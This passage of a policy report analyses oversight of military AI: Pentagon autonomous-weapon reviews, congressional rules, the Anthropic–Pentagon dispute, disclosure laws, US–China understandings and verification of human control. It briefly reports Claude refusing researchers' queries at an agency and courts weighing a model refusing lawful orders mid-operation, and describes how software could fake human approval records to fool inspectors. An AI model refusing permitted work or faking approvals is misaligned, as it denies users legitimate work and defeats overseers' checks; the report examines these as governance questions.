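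Other parts of the memo are better designed. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created a new risk. Officials must use another service's test results where relevant. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials must give an interim or conditional approval while the paperwork continues. This resembles sending a software update to 1% of computers first. A unit gets some protection early, and the reviewers learn from its experience before they approve the system for everyone.

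In the September version, a deputy general counsel was to help coordinate legal support and fielding reviews. Hegseth's November correction removed these passages, and the services now send their finished legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon didn't explain the change, which may only reflect a reorganisation. The task force exists to get counter-drone weapons into use, so its lawyer is not the ideal person to pass on doubts about them, though this matters little as long as he forwards every review unaltered.

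### Whether review is what slows fielding

The memo also contains some evidence on the claim that oversight delays weapons. It identifies four sources of delay: permission to connect a system to military networks, permission to use radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. None of these is the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Many counter-drone systems were slow to arrive even though they wouldn't need that review, because they are jammers or supervised defences of a base.

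The total delay also depends on whether the steps run one after another or at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network permission takes six months, the frequency permission four, the safety review three and the legal review two. If each step starts when the previous one ends, approval takes 15 months, and cutting the legal review to ten days, as Hegseth wants, saves less than two months. If all four start on the same day, approval takes six months, and cutting the legal review saves nothing because the network permission still takes six. The quickest reform is therefore often to start the reviews together. The next is to shorten the longest one, which may have nothing to do with safety or law.

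Budget delays can hold up a programme for longer than legal reviews do. The Pentagon has been working under a temporary funding law since the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, and that law runs until 11 December. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), programmes due to begin this fiscal year generally can't start until Congress passes full-year funding. A new autonomous system planned for 1 October will have waited at least ten weeks for a budget, seven times as long as Hegseth's target for a legal review.

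Senior review could still become a bottleneck. The National Law Review reports that on 1 October the acting secretary of the Army ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems so that they can be fielded by fiscal 2028. If many of these systems can select their own targets, the same few officials will have to review them at about the same time. A queue could form even if each review is quick. The remedy would be more staff to prepare the cases and early advice on which systems need review. The directive already provides a working group that can give this advice.

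### Ten projects and three employees

The Government Accountability Office's report of 14 October 2026 is the best recent evidence about the Pentagon's review staff. Its auditors surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions.

Most of the ten teams had at least begun to apply the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021 and include testing and continuous monitoring. But four officials said their projects' requirements were not in line with the tenets, according to KJZZ. A team can ignore the tenets without breaking a rule because they come from a memo rather than a formal instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out.

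A greater worry is that three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. An autonomous weapon under senior review must have a monitoring plan before it is fielded. We can't tell whether any of the three projects is such a weapon, but if one is, somebody will have to produce a plan before the second review or ask for a waiver.

The six teams that had identified risks in operational use may be doing better than that figure makes it seem, because new military software nearly always carries some risk, and a team that has found a risk can act on it. It would help to know whether the other four looked for risks. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are among the 300.

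The division that helps the rest of the Pentagon apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan for responsible AI. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other priorities had come first and that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised.

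Four parts of the department told the auditors that they had run into problems during those months that closer cooperation could have eased. Here a lack of oversight staff caused delays. A team that can't find anyone to explain a rule either guesses or waits, and outsiders could easily mistake the effects of seven missing experts for too much bureaucracy. The auditors link responsible practices to faster adoption of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

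The Pentagon agreed to deal with the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October. The staffing would cost little. If each of the seven employees cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $1.75 million, or about 48 seconds of spending at the roughly $1.14 trillion a year that both chambers' defence bills would authorise.

### What Congress might put into law

Those bills could also determine whether the barrier-removal board has power over the rules on autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that would write the directive's review process, and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. The board cannot override requirements set by statute, so putting the directive into law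 would matter even if Congress copied it word for word.

The committee's requirements are also more detailed than the directive's. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The senators still urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

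Supervision could be difficult to require everywhere. An operator can't supervise a drone once jamming has cut its radio link, which is when the Ukrainians found autonomy most useful. A strict reading of a supervision requirement would rule out such a drone, while a looser one would accept a timer or a boundary that ends the attack automatically. The looser reading seems better, provided the limit is in a separate program that the AI can't override.

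Two other provisions are easier to support. The department would have to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Inquiries usually follow only disasters, so recording near misses would add missing evidence without delaying any weapon. The committee would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although not for choosing nuclear targets. A legal ban would be worth having because in June Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance, which presumably included a 2024 framework that kept humans in control of nuclear decisions.

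The framework depends on people to carry it out. The committee would make the Pentagon's office of operational testing responsible for checking that autonomous systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If Congress adopts both, reviews will get slower, and somebody will cite the delay as a reason to waive them.

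None of this is law yet. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the committee's bill failed on 14 July, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Greenberg Traurig reports that staff from the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise. They were still negotiating in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the bill's support for the Autonomous Warfare Command was in doubt in early December.

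If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. That would delay the rules on autonomous weapons but might not weaken them. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, who wrote much of the Senate framework with Chris Coons, is in line to chair the committee that would start again.

### Britain and China

The British rules allow about as much automatic defence as the American ones. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. It draws the same narrow conclusion from this example as the American rules do from the 25-second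 missile.

Britain differs more in how it reports on itself. The UK Ministry of Defence has appointed senior officers for responsible AI across its organisation, and *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) publicly reports their progress in putting the policy into practice. The closest American equivalent in 2026 came from auditors who work for Congress. A ministry may judge itself too kindly, so Britain would benefit from an outside audit, but a regular report at least gives auditors something to check.

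China has published diplomatic positions but no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't say who in its armed forces must approve an autonomous weapon, or when. In a 2021 position paper, the Chinese government said that weapon systems must remain under human control. A year later, it said at the United Nations that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

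The Chinese paper defines an unacceptable weapon very narrowly, as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped once it has begun, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as the paper seems to require, an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. Neither the Harpy nor the V2U would clearly qualify, since neither is known to learn during its mission. The Chinese position therefore does little to show that China will keep people involved in individual strikes. It doesn't show that China has removed them either, and an American planner who assumes that it has does so out of fear, without enough evidence.

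## Limits set from outside: suppliers, disclosure laws and rival states

A secretary of defence can waive his department's rules, but some limits are at least partly beyond his control. A company can refuse to sell its software for certain uses, a legislature can make developers report what their systems do, and a rival state can offer to show restraint if his country does the same.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

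American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses", and that Anthropic dropped most of them but still ruled out those two uses.

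In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defends the two limits on different grounds. He objects to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons is that today's best AI isn't reliable enough to control them. He thinks such weapons may become critical for national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon research how to make them more reliable. Better test results could therefore remove much of his objection to the weapons but not to the surveillance.

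The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If that was true, the limits would have blocked nothing the department planned at the time. They might have mattered later, because the joint force may have to adopt completely autonomous systems, according to the targeting doctrine the department approved in April.

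On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. He threatened, if Anthropic refused, to either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the first threat implied his company was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's last offer made "virtually no progress" on the two uses (Fortune, 2026).

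On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The United States attacked Iran the next day, when it was still using Claude through Maven.

Speed played a small part in the quarrel. Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Calling a company during an attack would be a terrible way to get human approval, but the two sides could have agreed on exceptions beforehand, for example for defence against incoming missiles. Amodei says that, to his knowledge, the limits had not slowed the adoption of Claude at all. Removing Claude probably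 caused more delay than the limits had, because offices had 180 days to take it out of their systems and staff had to change software during a war.

### One company, two laws

The supply-chain-risk designation exists mainly to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge it in separate courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
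|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism? | Yes | No, it followed from the refusal of a contract term |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

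The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the government had backed away from Michael's claim. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The court agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but ruled that the government may not punish a company for criticising it.

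The D.C. Circuit considered the risk to the government as a user of Claude. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during fighting could lead to deaths. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that, in the court's view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even without further intervention by the company.

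This worry is sensible in general, because software that refuses an order affects a soldier the same way whether or not its maker meant harm. But there was little evidence for it in this case. The California court found that the refusals came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. It also found that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in the operation that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned.

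At a hearing in May, two of the appeal judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One of them, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box". Anthropic's position was that Claude should not choose whom to kill. If unpredictability is a reason to keep Claude out of military contracts, it is at least as good a reason for that restriction. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other models of this kind.

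The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to use FASCSA against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. This could discourage suppliers from saying openly where their products shouldn't be used, since they could avoid the risk of exclusion by keeping quiet about their doubts.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thinks FASCSA does require malicious intent. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full court, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three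 major cases since 2018, though three cases are a short record to predict from. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under FASCSA, but the California injunction still blocks the other designation.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If every supplier has its own list of forbidden uses, a commander with ten suppliers may have ten lists to follow and not know which one covers the program he is using. A supplier could also change its list during a war.

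The best argument for Anthropic is that a government can't make a product reliable by ordering it to be. If a helicopter maker had tested its engine only up to 5,000 metres and refused to sell it for flights at 7,000, nobody would accuse the company of taking command of the air force. The maker may know about faults the buyer hasn't seen. This supports Anthropic's position on weapons but not on surveillance, where the dispute is about law and values and a software company has no special expertise. There, Anthropic has to rely on a seller's ordinary freedom to decline business it thinks is wrong.

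Both arguments can be right, because the government decides how to use force and a company decides what to sell. If they disagree, the government can buy from someone else. Amodei accepted this and offered to help the government switch suppliers. The California court objected only to what the government did beyond switching.

NSPM-11 requires suppliers' products to meet standards that include steerability and reliability. The steerability standard gives the Pentagon a reason to reject a model that won't carry out lawful orders, and the reliability standard gives it a reason to listen when a maker says its model isn't good enough for a task. The Pentagon needs both, and it will hear fewer warnings about reliability if it punishes the companies that give them.

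One supplier's refusal does little to limit what an armed force does. OpenAI, a rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. As in the race models, a company that holds back alone loses the business and may change nothing. Its refusal has a large effect only if no other supplier is nearly as good, which is also when the Pentagon's complaint that a private company holds a veto is strongest.

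Legislation avoids this dilemma because elected representatives set limits that apply to every supplier. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The bill is looser than Anthropic's terms on weapons because it requires only appropriate levels of human judgment, which an autonomous weapon can satisfy.

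### What developers must disclose

Laws that make AI developers disclose risks mostly exempt military use. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The lawmakers reasoned that defence is a national responsibility and that international law is the better framework for war. The Act still covers the civilian use of a system that a company sells to both banks and an army, but not a version made for the army alone. Outside the military, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

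California's law on frontier AI, the most capable models, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

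The California law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer could comply fully without telling anyone how the Pentagon uses its model. A Senate bill would require large Pentagon AI suppliers to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This could fill part of the gap, and the reports could go to a committee in closed session.

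### The argument from China

Opponents of state laws like these often say the laws would help China. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with overly burdensome state laws. Leading the Future, a political group with funding from AI investors, made a similar argument against the RAISE Act. In December 2025, Trump said the United States was in a race with its adversaries when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

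Developers have taken different sides. Anthropic endorsed the California bill in September 2025, saying that it already did much of what the bill required and that, without a common rule, competition might tempt developers to disclose less. OpenAI wanted California to treat companies that meet federal or European standards as complying with its own. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, but it is different from claiming that disclosure itself makes a company lose a race.

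The California duties can be tested one at a time.

| Duty | Could it delay anything? | What might a rival learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Hardly, since the developer writes it once and updates it | How the developer tests, but little about how to build the model |
| Publish a report with a new model | Yes, if the report isn't ready | Roughly what the model can do, which a rival can also find out by using it |
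| Report an incident | No, because it has already happened, though the report takes up staff time in a crisis | Possibly a weakness, if the report leaks |

Suppose four people need two weeks to write the report on a new model. If they start after others have tested the model, the release is delayed by two weeks, which is a small gain for a Chinese competitor that is six months behind. They can avoid the delay by writing the report during the tests.

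Secrecy is the more serious concern, as it was in the dispute over Regulation AT. California lets developers leave trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or national security out of their disclosures, and it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Developers must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A company could still hide an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret, so the state should sometimes ask to see the full version.

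### What Trump and Xi agreed

States can also limit each other. On 16 November 2024, after a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The commitment doesn't cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends targets. It was probably easy to make, since neither government was openly proposing to let machines make that decision.

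Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and apparently went further. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described the understanding on television the next day, but gave three different rules. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

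| | People take part in any military decision AI makes | AI is not autonomous in major actions | A person takes part in launching any major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at a missile by itself | Breaks the rule, unless supervision counts | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| In a war that a president ordered, a large swarm picks its own targets | Breaks it, unless setting limits beforehand counts | Probably breaks it | Keeps it |
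| Software starts an offensive by itself | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |

Read strictly, the first rule would ban a gun the US Navy has used for decades, so it is hard to believe that Trump agreed to it in that form. The third would allow an army to automate every strike once a leader had ordered the war. The most useful reading lies between them, but it depends on what "major" means. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

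VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account is also vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence doesn't mention the armed forces. China had shown some interest in following up earlier talks. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports that in July its foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI.

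Trump's comments don't make the terms much clearer. In a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, an Indian newspaper, he says both leaders want regulations on AI, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may want only rules that the two governments make themselves.

Still, the understanding weakens the fifth premise of the case for speed, that no agreement can bind rivals to keep human approval. Both leaders seem willing to say that some decisions belong to people. If the two countries are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, saying so could help a little even without enforcement. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He also thinks commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments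 define which decisions must stay with people.

### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. The current group of government experts has a mandate to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding beforehand whether it would be legally binding. It is due to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

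The UN General Assembly can vote by majority, and over 150 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons there in late 2025. The United States and Russia voted against it. Such a majority can put pressure on governments, but it can't bind the states whose weapons matter most. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated that autonomous weapons are politically unacceptable and that states must ban them, according to the Russian state media report *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (Sputnik, 2026).

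Negotiators of a complete ban would have to decide what happens to the Phalanx and similar defences. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has supported a more practical proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and restrict the rest by target, area and duration. Such a treaty would allow automatic missile defence and still prohibit much of what worries critics. But states that agreed to it would still have to find out whether the others were obeying it.

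### Checking that a person is in the loop

Arms control works best with things inspectors can count. A missile silo takes months to build and is visible to satellites, but a drone that waits for its operator's approval during an inspection may run different software the next day and look exactly the same.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check it again on later visits. But armies update drones every few weeks for good reasons, so a changed fingerprint would not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to study each new version, and few armed forces would show a rival the code that guides their weapons. In a war, an army could also install different software as soon as the inspectors left.

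Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that inspectors check records of attacks. A tamper-proof device would store the order for each attack and what the operator saw. The government would keep these records secret and give an international body only their digital fingerprints. After a disputed attack, the body could ask for the full record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it.

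The body could also ask for records at random. Suppose an army let machines carry out 5% of its strikes without approval and had no valid record for them. If the body checked 50 strikes, it would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that wasn't approved. But an army could cheat by having software press the approval button and create perfect records. Even an honest record shows only that somebody pressed the button, so the officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would pass the check.

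Such a system would therefore be better at settling disputes after an accident than at stopping a state determined to cheat. States that want more assurance could limit things that are easier to see, such as the number of armed drones near a border or the types of missile that fly without a radio link. These limits reduce the damage weapons can do without human oversight, but they don't ensure that a person stays in the loop.

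### What a warning can do

Governments can tell each other about accidents without verifying anyone's software. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Mint reports that Bessent has met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, to set up a dialogue through which the United States and China can notify each other of AI-related threats. A similar promise about autonomous weapons would not slow either side down, because it would apply only after something had gone wrong.

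A message helps less if an attacker would be likely to send it too. Suppose a drone from country A has fired on a ship from country B, and B thinks there is a 60% chance that an attack has begun. In Schelling's model, if a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, B strikes when the chance is above 50%. Now A calls to say that the drone malfunctioned. If A would make this call after 90% of real accidents but before only 30% of real attacks, the chance of an attack falls to 33%, and B does not strike. If A would call equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 60%. A can make the call more convincing by making a sacrifice that B can see, such as landing its other drones.

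With the same numbers, the chance of an attack rises to 91% if B expects a call and none comes. A channel that exists on paper but doesn't work in a crisis may therefore be worse than no channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A warning also has to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for ordering a nuclear launch. It was a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.
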